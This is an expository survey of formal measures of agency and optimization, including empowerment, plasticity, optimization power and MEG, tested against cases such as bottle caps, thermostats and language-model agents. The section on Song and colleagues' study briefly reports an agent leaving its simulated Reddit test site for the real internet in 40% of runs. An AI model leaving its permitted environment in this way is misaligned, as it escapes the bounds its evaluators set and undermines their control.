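*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses effective empowerment to evaluate language models that act over many steps. The paper measures how much an action reveals about the state of the environment a random number of steps later, averaged over the states the agent visits.

Counting states doesn't work well with text, because different sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues convert the text into lists of numbers and train a model to distinguish what happened later in a run from observations in other runs. They score the model with and without showing it the agent's action, and the average difference between the scores is their estimate of empowerment. In two text games (a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle), the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly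 calculated values. When the researchers paraphrased the grid's descriptions, the typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for counting.

Agents with higher empowerment generally earned more reward in these games. Without the instruction to reason step by step, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

The results on simulated websites were mixed. Song and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, which are now well behind the best. Empowerment and reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three kinds of site, but no clear relationship on a shopping site, where the tasks required reasoning about prices. Across all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39. On an imitation of Reddit, one model failed most tasks but had fairly high empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for the real internet.

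In a customer-service test, the smaller models scored higher on retail tasks because they invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages. As with the board of switches, the models could influence these messages but had no use for them.

Song and colleagues also suggest using empowerment to detect when an agent gains access to something important. In 182 runs, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could manage an online shop, and it succeeded in 137. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the estimates are somewhat inaccurate, but the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

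### Assistants that leave the decisions to people

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. They cut off existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next part was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold.

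A person loses little empowerment by letting the assistant write predictable text, because that text carries little information about the future. But unpredictable text doesn't always give a person much influence. The name of a variable, for example, may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. The method therefore uses unpredictability as a rough substitute for empowerment.

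In simulated tests on 554 competition problems, a language model played the programmer. On average, its success rate was 192% higher with these assistants than with assistants trained on continuations chosen without regard to predictability.

Eighteen people then compared one of these assistants with an untrained model limited to 20 word fragments per suggestion. Fourteen of them expected to enjoy the trained assistant more, a majority that chance would produce about once in 65 studies. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. The trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, so people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. The simulated tests used a probability threshold of about 80%, but the researchers chose a threshold of 1/16 (6.25%) for the assistant that people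 tried, after a pilot study.

### Plasticity

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define the reverse of empowerment, an agent's *plasticity*, as how much its observations influence its actions. They measure it with *directed information*, a form of mutual information that counts only the influence of earlier events on later ones. An agent that ignores its observations has zero plasticity.

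If we treat the environment as a second agent whose observations are the first agent's actions, then each agent's plasticity is the other's empowerment. In poker, for example, a player with more chips can make a wider range of bets, so she has more empowerment and her opponent has more to respond to.

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can't maximize both empowerment and plasticity over the same period. For a particular agent and environment, the influence of actions on observations and the influence of observations on actions add up to the mutual information between the full sequences of actions and observations. Suppose that at each of ten steps, an agent takes one of two actions and makes one of two observations. Neither sequence can carry more than 10 bits, so its empowerment and plasticity add up to at most 10 bits. If its actions determine all ten observations, it learns nothing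 from them beyond the effects of its own actions.

A mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a switch, illustrates the trade-off between plasticity and empowerment. At one end of the row, the switch does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can only observe. At the other end, the mouse controls the light completely, so it learns nothing new from the light. The switches become more reliable from the first end to the second, and the mouse gives up some plasticity for empowerment as it moves in that direction.

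The definition gives an odd result in predictable environments. If someone finds her way through a maze by reading signs that never change, her plasticity is zero even though she follows every sign, because her own moves determine which signs she sees. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory instead. If she can't remember all her earlier moves, she can still learn something new from a sign.

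## Which systems the measures count as agents

Someone who finds her way through a maze by reading signs is plainly an agent, even if her plasticity is zero. Optimization power, the device-or-agent test, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) and empowerment also conflict with common sense, and with one another, in much simpler cases.

In one hypothetical case, a cap keeps water in a bottle, and without the cap the water would stay in only one time in 1,024. In a second case, water runs down a smooth slope and reaches the bottom in ten steps, each of which could go left or right. In a third, a thermostat keeps a room within a degree of its setting, and without it the room would be that close one sixteenth of the time. Natural selection and a strong chess program are two more cases.

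The last pair comes from Stuart Armstrong, who remarked in 2012 that an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. Suppose both want grain. Each year the king issues one of 1,024 decrees at random, and even the worst leaves him in the richest 1/4,096 of households. The peasant has 16 ways to plant a small field, always picks the best one for that year's weather, and ends up in the richest quarter. Every decree and every way of planting has a different, visible result.

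| Case | Optimization power | Device or agent | MEG | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | *High* (10 bits) | Even odds | 0 | 0 |
| Water running downhill | 10 bits or 0, depending on the baseline | Device | 10 bits if each step counts as a decision | 0 |
| Thermostat | 4 bits | *Borderline* | Up to 1 bit per choice | Up to 1 bit per choice |
| Natural selection | *High* | Undefined | Depends on what counts as a decision | Undefined |
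| Chess program | High | Agent | High | 4.3 bits on the first move |
| Brilliant peasant | *Lower than the king* (2 bits) | Agent | 4 bits per choice | 4 bits per choice |
| Foolish king | *Higher than the peasant* (12 bits) | Device | 0 | 10 bits per choice |

The verdicts in italics were published by Daniel Filan (the cap), Orseau and colleagues (the thermostat), Yudkowsky (natural selection) and Armstrong (the king and the peasant). The other entries, and all the numbers, come from applying the definitions to these cases.

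### Why the verdicts differ

The king scores higher than the peasant because optimization power measures results. Armstrong did not see this as a flaw, since he wanted to know how powerful a system is in practice rather than in other circumstances. But the order reverses if the baseline is a random choice among each person's own options. The peasant then scores 4 bits, while the king averages 1.44 bits through luck alone. MEG always compares a system's choices with random ones, so it favors the peasant too.

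The comparison with random choices also explains why water scores so high. Gravity can make steps differ from random ones as easily as a goal can, and MEG doesn't test whether a mechanism would explain the steps equally well, as the device-or-agent test does. Orseau and colleagues discuss a falling stone. Newton's laws predict its parabola directly, whereas if we describe the stone as wanting to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows that path.

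The thermostat is on a "knife edge" because its mechanism ("if it's too cold, start heating") is about as simple to describe as its goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The cap also gets even odds, because it can only do one thing and both descriptions predict that perfectly. The king counts as a device because neither description predicts his random decrees well, and the one with goals does slightly worse.

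The test can't score natural selection because it assumes a clearly identified system that receives inputs and produces outputs. Empowerment needs actions and sensors, which natural selection also lacks. Where empowerment applies, it doesn't measure skill. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, so a champion program and one that moves at random both start with log<sub>2</sub> 20, or 4.3 bits, of empowerment.

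### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018, Filan used the bottle cap as a counterexample to a family of definitions of optimization. Under these definitions, as he restates them in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved better than it would be without the system, or with the system's parts randomly scrambled. The cap counts as optimizing for keeping water in the bottle, because without the cap, or with a hole in it, the water would evaporate or spill. Filan thinks this is wrong because the cap is just a rigid object, and the people who designed it did the optimizing.

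Filan admitted that this example doesn't refute Yudkowsky's full account, because Yudkowsky ascribes a goal only if no better description is available, and "a rigid object of this shape" is a better one. But Filan was uneasy about relying on this condition. He thought that a program that pursues a goal badly, in complicated ways that we could predict exactly from its source code, should still count as an optimizer.

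Filan's second example is his own liver, which has no simple description. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and if the rest of his body stays as it is, there is hardly anything the liver could do differently that would make him much richer. By the definitions he was criticizing, it is therefore an excellent optimizer of his bank balance, although it actually breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

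One reader proposed that the designer is the optimizer and the cap is merely downstream of it. The reader first defined an object as downstream of an optimizer for some goal if the goal is achieved much better because the object exists. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream of something that maximizes the number of Holiday Inns. The reader added that the optimizer must have helped cause the object, which excludes the crust. But this definition works only if we can already recognize the designer as an optimizer, so we still need a way to identify optimizers.

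Altair's toolbox *Draft* offers counterfactual optimization as a more precise way to discuss bottle caps. A cap scores well if most of the other bottles in the average have no cap and dry out, just as the robot scored well when it kept one room tidy while the others decayed. If all the bottles have caps, every cap scores zero. The score measures how much difference the cap makes, but it doesn't show that the cap isn't an optimizer. A commenter on the draft thought the cap's real failing was that it stops keeping the water in if its surroundings change.

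Another of Filan's readers made a similar point with a superintelligent bottle cap that has its own manufacturing equipment and is dedicated to staying on its bottle. If nobody disturbs it, it does exactly what an ordinary cap does. The two behave differently only when someone tries to pull them off, so we can't distinguish them by observing a single undisturbed outcome.

### Flint's optimizing systems

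Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* includes this kind of robustness. An optimizing system must reach a small set of target configurations from many starting points (the *basin of attraction*) despite disturbances.

A ball in a valley qualifies. The basin is every place in the valley where the ball could start, and the target is the bottom. The ball still reaches the bottom if we push it partway back up, but not if we turn it into a cube, so the system withstands only some kinds of change. Adding a robot with the same target makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. But the robot also adds weaknesses, because changing a single bit in its memory might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. Flint sees the difference between gravity and the robot as one of degree.

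His other main example is a tree in a sealed space 100 meters on each side. Most arrangements of the atoms in this space are a haze of gas, and only a tiny fraction contain a living tree. The basin is the set of arrangements with a viable tree, including those with just a seed in the ground, and the target is the set with a fully grown tree of any shape. The tree keeps growing toward the target if we strip its leaves or cut off a branch, and it may sprout a new trunk if we cut through the old one. Unlike the robot and the ball, the tree has no separate part that does the optimizing. Its DNA doesn't qualify, because there is a copy in every cell and it can't do anything without the rest of the cell.

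Flint accepts cases that the device-or-agent test rejects, because he asks only whether the whole system converges, not whether any part of it has a goal. He thinks we look for a central mind with intentions because we project our picture of ourselves onto the world.

The bottle cap fails because nothing converges. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the basin and the target are the same, and a molecule that we move outside doesn't come back. We can also express this in bits. If all the configurations in the basin are equally likely under the baseline, reaching the target has an optimization power of

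$$\log_2\frac{\text{size of the basin}}{\text{size of the target}}.$$

For the cap this is log<sub>2</sub> 1, or zero. The cap scores 10 bits only if the baseline is a bottle without a cap.

Flint counts a person trying to make money, together with the economy, as an optimizing system. He rejects the question of whether the liver is the optimizer because he thinks it makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. His position is consistent, but it won't help someone who wants to know which part of a system to watch.

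Some of his other verdicts are harder to defend. He says a billiard table with moving balls is not an optimizing system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest. But the balls all come to rest whichever one we nudge, and the configurations with every ball at rest are a very small set compared with those with balls in motion. Since Flint allows the tree to end up in many different shapes, he should also accept this set of resting configurations as a target.

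Flint also overstates the basin of a program that calculates √2. The program starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². He points out that we can overwrite the guess while the program is running and still get the right answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong one. This works for positive guesses that aren't too large, but not for every number the computer can store. With his step size, a guess of −1 leads to −√2, and a guess of 100 leads to larger and larger numbers.

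A more serious difficulty is that Flint applies his definition to physically closed systems, but the laws of physics never merge two states of a closed system into one. Friction turns the ball's energy into heat, which can spread in a huge number of ways, so if we count the positions and speeds of all the atoms, there are no fewer possible final states than starting states. The target is smaller than the basin only if we count the ball's positions and ignore the heat.

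### Optimization without agency

A reviewer of Flint's essay noted that mathematicians already call such a target an *attractor*, and argued that an agent must also learn, meaning that it can steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer warned that without this requirement, pandemics and runaway global warming would belong in the same category as dangerous AI, although they need very different solutions.

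Altair accepts a broad category of optimization that includes balls rolling into basins, and wants to understand it before turning to agents. The wiki page *Defining optimization* calls attractors "boring optimization". Most definitions include them, but people are usually interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive.

*The Road to Wanting*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, counts the behavior of thermostats and amoebas as "wantlike", but not that of a rock rolling downhill, even though a physicist might say casually that the rock wants to be closer to the center of the Earth. Optimization power can't capture this distinction, because a rock at the bottom of a hill can score as many bits as a thermostat.

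### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if someone widened the pipe.

In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right succeeds with probability

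$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70.$$

If the experimenters change the odds so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.30. A mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. It will also choose left if the odds for the cheese stay at their original values but the ice carries the mouse to the wrong side 75% of the time.

Two more experiments show what the mouse is trying to achieve. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it also stops adapting to changes in the location of the cheese, so it was adapting because of the effects its choice would have. An algorithm uses experiments like these to identify the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as the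 goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, though real agents often don't. Another is that no two agents share a goal. Without that assumption, the algorithm would treat a person and a robot assisting her as a single agent.

A human passes the test because she would act differently if we told her that her actions had new effects. A thermostat on its own fails. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues consider reinforcement learning an agent. They usually don't count the policy it produces as one, because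 the policy stops adapting when training ends.

The two tests disagree about AlphaGo's policy network. Orseau and colleagues would describe it by its goal, but it fails the other test because it would keep making the same moves if the rules changed so that the loser won. Both results can be right because a fixed policy can fit a goal very closely. Language models are harder to classify because a model with fixed weights can still change its actions when told in a prompt that their effects have changed.

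The test also handles the other cases fairly well. Water fails because it will run downhill into a pit that stops it from reaching the bottom. Filan's liver isn't optimizing his income, because it wouldn't stop making proteins if making them started to cost him money. Filan's Go player would play differently under different rules, so he counts as an agent, even though his side would be more likely to win if he disappeared and the master behind him took over. Natural selection passes too, because a moth population gets darker if dark moths begin to survive better than pale ones.

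Kenton and colleagues object that the device-or-agent test might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, because the test depends only on what a system actually does. This objection seems too harsh, since "it stays where it is" is at least as simple as any description of the rock's goals. Their stronger objection is that if a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behavior already takes only one bit to describe, so ascribing a goal can't make the description shorter.

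Matt MacDermott worked on both *Discovering Agents* and MEG. In the MEG paper, MacDermott and colleagues note that the intervention test from *Discovering Agents* gives only a yes-or-no answer and requires someone to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them. MEG measures degrees of goal-directedness, but only from behavior in the circumstances we happen to observe. They suggest that interventions might help distinguish a system's true goals from goals that only fit its behavior so far.

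Interventions reveal a system's goal only if the system finds out about them. In a comment on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a commenter imagines Alice, who has lived her whole life in a room with one button. People have given her every proof that pressing it creates nice paintings, but it destroys them. Alice loves paintings, so she presses it regularly. If we judge her by the results, she seems to want to destroy paintings. If we secretly change what the button does, she keeps pressing it, so she seems not to care about paintings. To discover her goal, we have to convince her that the button has changed, and with an unfamiliar system we may not know how to do that.

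### Looking inside

Filan concluded from his examples that a definition of optimization should refer to how a system works internally. He wanted to be able to check whether a program is an optimizer before running it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) took this approach, counting a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. This definition excludes the bottle cap, but also thermostats and plants.

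In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) responds that there are two kinds of optimization. A *selection* process tries out many candidates, gets feedback on each, and keeps the best. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every decision counts. Optimization power is easier to apply to selection, because we can compare the final choice with a random candidate. A missile has no list of candidates, so we have to decide where else it might have gone.

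Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program controls a game, in which it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by selecting among many possibilities. Natural selection is a selection process that produces controllers, such as animals.

Demski arranges some examples from least to most agent-like. Bottle caps have no meaningful sensors or ways to act. Thermostats correct deviations from a target, and plants are like very complicated thermostats. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target, but it probably steers by formulas instead of searching through plans, as chess programs do. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before chess programs in this order, and suggests someone might invent a measure of "control power" that rates bottle caps very low and thermostats high.

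MEG partly fits that description. It gives zero to the cap and to a thermostat that switches at random, and up to 1 bit per choice to a working thermostat. Empowerment gives both thermostats the same score. But MEG can also give water 10 bits for running downhill, so it doesn't distinguish control from simple physics.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) combines empowerment with curiosity. In this view, an agent seeks out things it can't yet predict while keeping control of its situation, and we can score a system by how close its objective is to an ideal agent's. But in Kapelko's formula, an agent *minimizes* a sum that includes its empowerment, which would make it give up control. Even with the sign corrected, the score would compare every system with a single set of motives. A chess program that cared only about winning could then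 score as less agentic than one that explored unusual positions for their own sake.

Tests that look for an internal search also miss some systems that seem to be optimizing. For example, a program can find the minimum of a function by solving an equation, without trying any candidates. One of Flint's readers objected that such a program doesn't gradually converge on the answer either.

A chess program with a wrong rule for how knights move may find the best move according to its own model and still lose the game. Demski would judge the program as a selector by how good its choices are within that model, and as a controller by what happens on the real board. It could therefore score high as a selector and low as a controller.

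## What happens when outcomes are described differently

A chess program's score can change even if the program plays the same games. Suppose the baseline makes every listed result equally likely. If we list the results as win, draw and loss, a win scores log<sub>2</sub> 3, or 1.58 bits. If we list stalemate, repetition and agreement as separate kinds of draw, there are five results, and the same win scores 2.32 bits.

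The score for a win changes only because, after dividing draws into three kinds, we recount the results and give each an equal probability. If the three kinds instead shared the 1/3 probability that draws had before, a win would still score 1.58 bits.

### Renaming and merging

Suppose we give every outcome *x* a new name *f*(*x*), with different names for different outcomes, and each outcome keeps its baseline probability and its place in the preference ordering. The outcomes at least as good as *f*(*x*) are then the renamed versions of the outcomes at least as good as *x*, so

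$$\mathrm{OP}(f(x))=-\log_2\sum_{y\succeq x}P'(f(y))=-\log_2\sum_{y\succeq x}P(y)=\mathrm{OP}(x),$$

where *P*′ is the baseline under the new names. A footnote in Altair's introductory *Draft* makes the same point about outcomes laid out along a line. We can stretch or squeeze the line as we like, provided that the outcomes stay in order and take their probabilities with them.

Merging tied outcomes also leaves the score unchanged, as long as their probabilities are added together. Altair's example ranks three coin tosses by the number of heads. The eight equally likely sequences fall into four ranks, with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Three heads scores 3 bits and two heads scores 1 bit, whether we list sequences or totals. But if someone saw only the four totals and assigned them equal probabilities, three heads would score 2 bits.

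Merging outcomes that rank next to each other can lower a score but never raise it. Let *B* be the merged outcome that contains *x*, and let *w* be the worst outcome in *B*. Someone who records only *B* has to count everything from *w* upward as at least as good, so

$$\mathrm{OP}(B)=-\log_2\sum_{y\succeq w}P(y)\le-\log_2\sum_{y\succeq x}P(y)=\mathrm{OP}(x).$$

In Armstrong's example of eight equally likely states, X6 scores 2 bits. If we distinguish only the top half from the bottom half, X6 scores 1 bit. X4 scores 1 bit either way, because it is the worst state in the top half.

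Merging outcomes from different parts of the ranking is riskier, because the ordering doesn't determine where the merged outcome belongs. If we combine X0 and X7 into "an extreme state" and rank it first, a system that reaches X0 scores 2 bits instead of 0.

Even merging neighboring outcomes can reverse which of two systems has the higher average score. A system that reaches X3 or X7 with equal probability averages 1.84 bits, while one that always reaches X5 scores 1.42. If we record only which half of the ranking the outcome falls in, the first system averages 0.5 bits and the second scores 1.

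### Counting again

Suppose the worst of the eight states is that a machine breaks down, and we now count nine ways it could break down as separate outcomes. If we treat the resulting 16 outcomes as equally likely, the tail probability of X6 falls from 2/8 to 2/16, and its score rises from 2 bits to 3. If we instead split the best state into nine, ten of the 16 outcomes are at least as good as X6, and its score falls to 0.68 bits. We can make X6's score as high as we like by splitting the worst state finely enough. With 2,097,145 ways of breaking down, X6 would score 20 bits.

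Splitting the worst state into nine adds exactly 1 bit to the score of every better state, so X7 still scores 1 bit more than X6. Splitting the best state, X7, into nine changes both the scores and the differences between them. X7 falls to 0.83 bits, only 0.15 bits more than X6.

Armstrong described a system that prints a non-negative whole number and prefers smaller numbers. It prints 0. If it can print up to ten digits, there are 10<sup>10</sup> possible numbers and 0 scores 33.2 bits. If it can print up to twenty digits, 0 scores 66.4 bits because there are more worse numbers, even though the system does the same thing.

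The choice of variable has the same effect with continuous quantities. Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides of up to 1 meter, and larger squares are better. If all side lengths are equally likely, a side of at least 0.9 meters has a probability of 0.1, so a square with a side of 0.9 meters scores 3.32 bits. The same square has an area of 0.81 square meters. If all areas are equally likely, an area of at least 0.81 square meters has a probability of 0.19, and the square scores 2.40 bits.

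Both descriptions rank the squares identically, but a distribution that is uniform over sides isn't uniform over areas. If we start with uniform sides and convert them to areas correctly, small areas become more probable, and the score is 3.32 bits again. We can choose the baseline by looking at the squares that an unadjusted machine cuts, since "uniform" could refer to either sides or areas.

Units cause a similar problem in Altair's toolbox *Draft*, which considers how much a score changes when we slightly disturb each part of a system's state. Sorting these changes by size could show where the system is most fragile, but Altair doubts that the comparison is always meaningful, because position and momentum have different units. For example, suppose moving a rocket lowers the score by 2 bits per meter and tilting it lowers the score by 0.5 bits per degree. Position then looks more fragile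 than tilt. If we measure position in centimeters instead, moving the rocket lowers the score by 0.02 bits per centimeter, and tilt looks more fragile.

### Infinitely many outcomes

A reader asked Altair about outcomes that have probability zero but happen anyway, such as any particular real number between 0 and 1. These outcomes usually get finite scores, because the score uses the probability of an outcome at least as good as the one reached. If all these numbers are equally likely and smaller ones are better, reaching 0.001 scores 9.97 bits. Only reaching exactly 0 scores infinity, and Altair accepts this because hitting 0 by chance would be infinitely surprising.

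Choosing a baseline is harder when the outcomes are all the positive whole numbers, because they can't all be equally likely. Suppose larger numbers are better and a system reaches one million. If the baseline gives each number *n* a probability of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, the tail probability is 2<sup>−999,999</sup> and the score is 999,999 bits. If it gives *n* a probability of 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), the tail probability is one in a million and the score is 19.9 bits. The preference ordering gives no reason to choose one baseline over the other.

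### Ranking whole histories

A ranking of states at a single moment also doesn't determine a ranking of histories. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* raises the problem of comparing two agents over time when we know only which states are better. Suppose two gardeners work for three months, and we rank the state of each garden from X0 to X7 at the end of each month. One garden is at X5 every time, while the other is at X2, then X4, then X7.

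| Basis of comparison | Steady garden | Improving garden | Better garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after three months | X5 | X7 | Improving |
| State after two months | X5 | X4 | Steady |
| Best state | X5 | X7 | Improving |
| Median state | X5 | X4 | Steady |
| Worst state | X5 | X2 | Steady |
| Sum of scores, eight equally likely states | 4.25 bits | 4.42 bits | Improving |
| Sum of scores, X7 counted as nine states | 1.62 bits | 1.44 bits | Steady |

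When states are only ranked, *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* allows only summaries of a history such as its best, worst or median state, because averaging requires numbers. Each summary is biased. Using the best state favors someone who reaches a peak once, while using the worst favors someone who lets things deteriorate least. Requiring every state to be at least as good as the one before would exclude a gardener who digs up a bed to replant it. Dividing the history into episodes still leaves the question of how to summarize each episode.

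Adding up scores in bits, possibly with less weight on later months, does give an answer. But then the best agent is the one that maximizes a sum of rewards, and the essay expresses doubt that a pure ordering is still useful. The sum also depends on the baseline, as the last two rows show. *Order-theoretic optimization* agrees that an ordering can show whether a trajectory is going up, but says that comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize typically requires a probability measure or a utility function.

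Altair replied, in a comment that the essay quotes, that he never combines states over time, because only the final state matters. If someone wants to have had flowers for a wedding in the second month, her memory of them is part of the final state. Altair recognized that this works less well if we rank only the environment and leave out the agent's mind. The approach also requires choosing when the final state occurs.

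### Choosing the target and the options for MEG

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) depends on which variables we count as the target. A mouse that always turns left scores zero toward the cheese but gets the maximum score of 1 bit toward its own move, because the goal of turning left predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy has the maximum score toward its own actions if we allow enough utility functions. A mouse that follows the cheese goes left and right equally often, so the target must include the cheese's position as well as the mouse's move.

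MacDermott and colleagues try to avoid this by leaving actions out of the target and using, for example, states of the environment. But a state can show which action was taken. The mouse that always turns left always ends up on the left, so it still scores 1 bit when the target is its position.

They also warn that the score may depend on whether a variable has two values or many. Suppose a mouse can choose between a large and a small piece of cheese and always takes the large one. The mouse scores zero if the target records only whether it gets cheese, but 1 bit if the target also records the size. A finer target can never lower the highest score over all utility functions, because every utility function of the coarse target is also a utility function of the fine one.

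Changing the list of *actions*, however, can change the score, because MEG compares behavior with a random choice among them. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and a mouse goes right half the time. If the options are "left" and "right", the mouse scores zero. If we list walking, running and creeping left as separate options, a random choice goes right only a quarter of the time, and the same mouse scores 0.21 bits. The same problem arises when outcomes are counted differently.

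MacDermott and colleagues caution that a low score may only mean that we chose the wrong variables.

### Choosing the sensors for empowerment

Empowerment depends on what a system can sense. Klyubin and colleagues showed this by simulating a robot in a grid with a box in the middle. If the robot can push the box and sense the box's position, empowerment is higher near the box, because different paths to the same cell can leave the box in different places. If the robot can push the box but not sense it, empowerment is the same everywhere. The robot can bring about as many states of the world in both cases, but without the sensor it can't tell some of them apart.

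If the box can't move, it gets in the way and lowers empowerment nearby, whether or not the agent senses it. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) describes a related invariance. If actions affect only one feature of the state, empowerment selects the same actions whatever the value of the uncontrollable feature.

But an uncontrollable feature can matter if it changes what the actions do. Suppose a hidden coin decides whether a button turns a lamp on or off. A system that senses only the lamp has zero empowerment. If it also senses the coin, it can work out whether the button was pressed, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

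If a sensor records the system's own commands, the system can have high empowerment even when those commands affect nothing else. With such a sensor, a system with 1,024 unconnected buttons has 10 bits of empowerment. If the earlier grid robot remembers which of its 25 two-step sequences it used, its empowerment is 4.64 bits whether it is in the open, beside a wall or in a corner. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-knowing, all-powerful agent no longer finds any place better than another.

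*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit by defining a sensor as a selection of the parts of the state that the agent "seeks to control". This reintroduces something like a goal into a measure that was supposed to need none. If we select the lamp and leave out the robot's position, we have already decided that the lamp matters and the robot's position doesn't.

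Continuous states add a problem with units. *C-STEP* (2026) explains that if actions determine a continuous state exactly, the state can carry unlimited information about them, so empowerment is infinite everywhere. *C-STEP* adds the same small amount of noise to every state and arrives at the logarithm of the volume of the reachable set.

That volume depends on how we measure it. A robot that can reach any point within 1 meter has a reachable area of 3.14 square meters, or 31,416 square centimeters. The base-2 logarithm is 1.65 in square meters and 14.94 in square centimeters. Changing the unit shifts every state's score equally, so comparisons stay the same, but other changes of scale can reverse them. Suppose one machine can produce any tone from 100 to 200 hertz and another any tone from 1,000 to 1,200. In hertz, the second machine's range is twice as wide, so it scores 1 bit higher.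 In octaves, the first machine covers 1 and the second only 0.26, so the first scores 1.93 bits higher. A real sensor's errors determine which tones it can distinguish, and counting those tones settles the comparison.

### This cheese or any cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goals have no definite level of detail. If a mouse heads for a piece of mozzarella, it might want that piece, any mozzarella, any cheese, or just something to stop its hunger. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. They ask how we can distinguish any goal from the same goal with one more condition added.

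Adding a condition to a goal can change the measured optimization power. If a tennis player has an even chance of winning under the baseline and a one-in-eight chance of winning within an hour, a win within an hour scores 1 bit if the goal is to win and 3 bits if the goal is to win within an hour. Yudkowsky's penalty for the bits needed to state a goal reduces this advantage, because the second goal takes more bits to state.

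Experiments can settle some of these questions. For example, we can replace the mozzarella with cheddar and see whether the mouse still comes. But we can never test every condition, and if the mouse has only encountered mozzarella, its past behavior is equally consistent with seeking cheese and seeking mozzarella.

Rajcic and Søgaard reject any objective measure of goal-directedness, but they accept that existing measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions prominently and apply them only in suitable settings. The granularity problem supports this modest conclusion. Some levels of detail can still be better than others, since a mouse ignoring cheddar is evidence against the goal "any cheese".

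### The argument that agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that the observer makes. They take four conditions for agency, largely from work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on such a commitment.

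1. **An agent has a boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, we can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only the last few layers. Its best policy can differ depending on which we choose.
2. **An agent is the source of its actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls over has been hit by a wrecking ball. To decide such cases with a causal model, we have to choose its variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their test for agents is relative to this choice.
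3. **An agent has a goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, to rule out meaningless goals.
4. **An agent adapts.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so we may call it adaptive. We may also call it unchanging, because it always gives the same output for the same input.

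Since agency requires all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is frame-dependent too. They call the argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion is stronger than they justify. Under the second premise, the choice of variables changes the verdict in some cases, but the conclusion covers *any* measurement of agency. Also, even if each condition depends on the frame, whether a system meets all of them may not. A rock might count as adaptive in some frames and as having a goal in others, yet fail at least one condition in every frame, so that it isn't an agent in any of them. To show that a particular system's status depends on the frame, we need one acceptable frame in which it meets all four conditions and another in which it doesn't.

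Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but the existence of several possible frames doesn't show that it is. They themselves suggest that we might select frames by how well each one predicts or explains.

### Frames in physics

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 meter per second in a train moving at 30 meters per second, her speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one number into the other.

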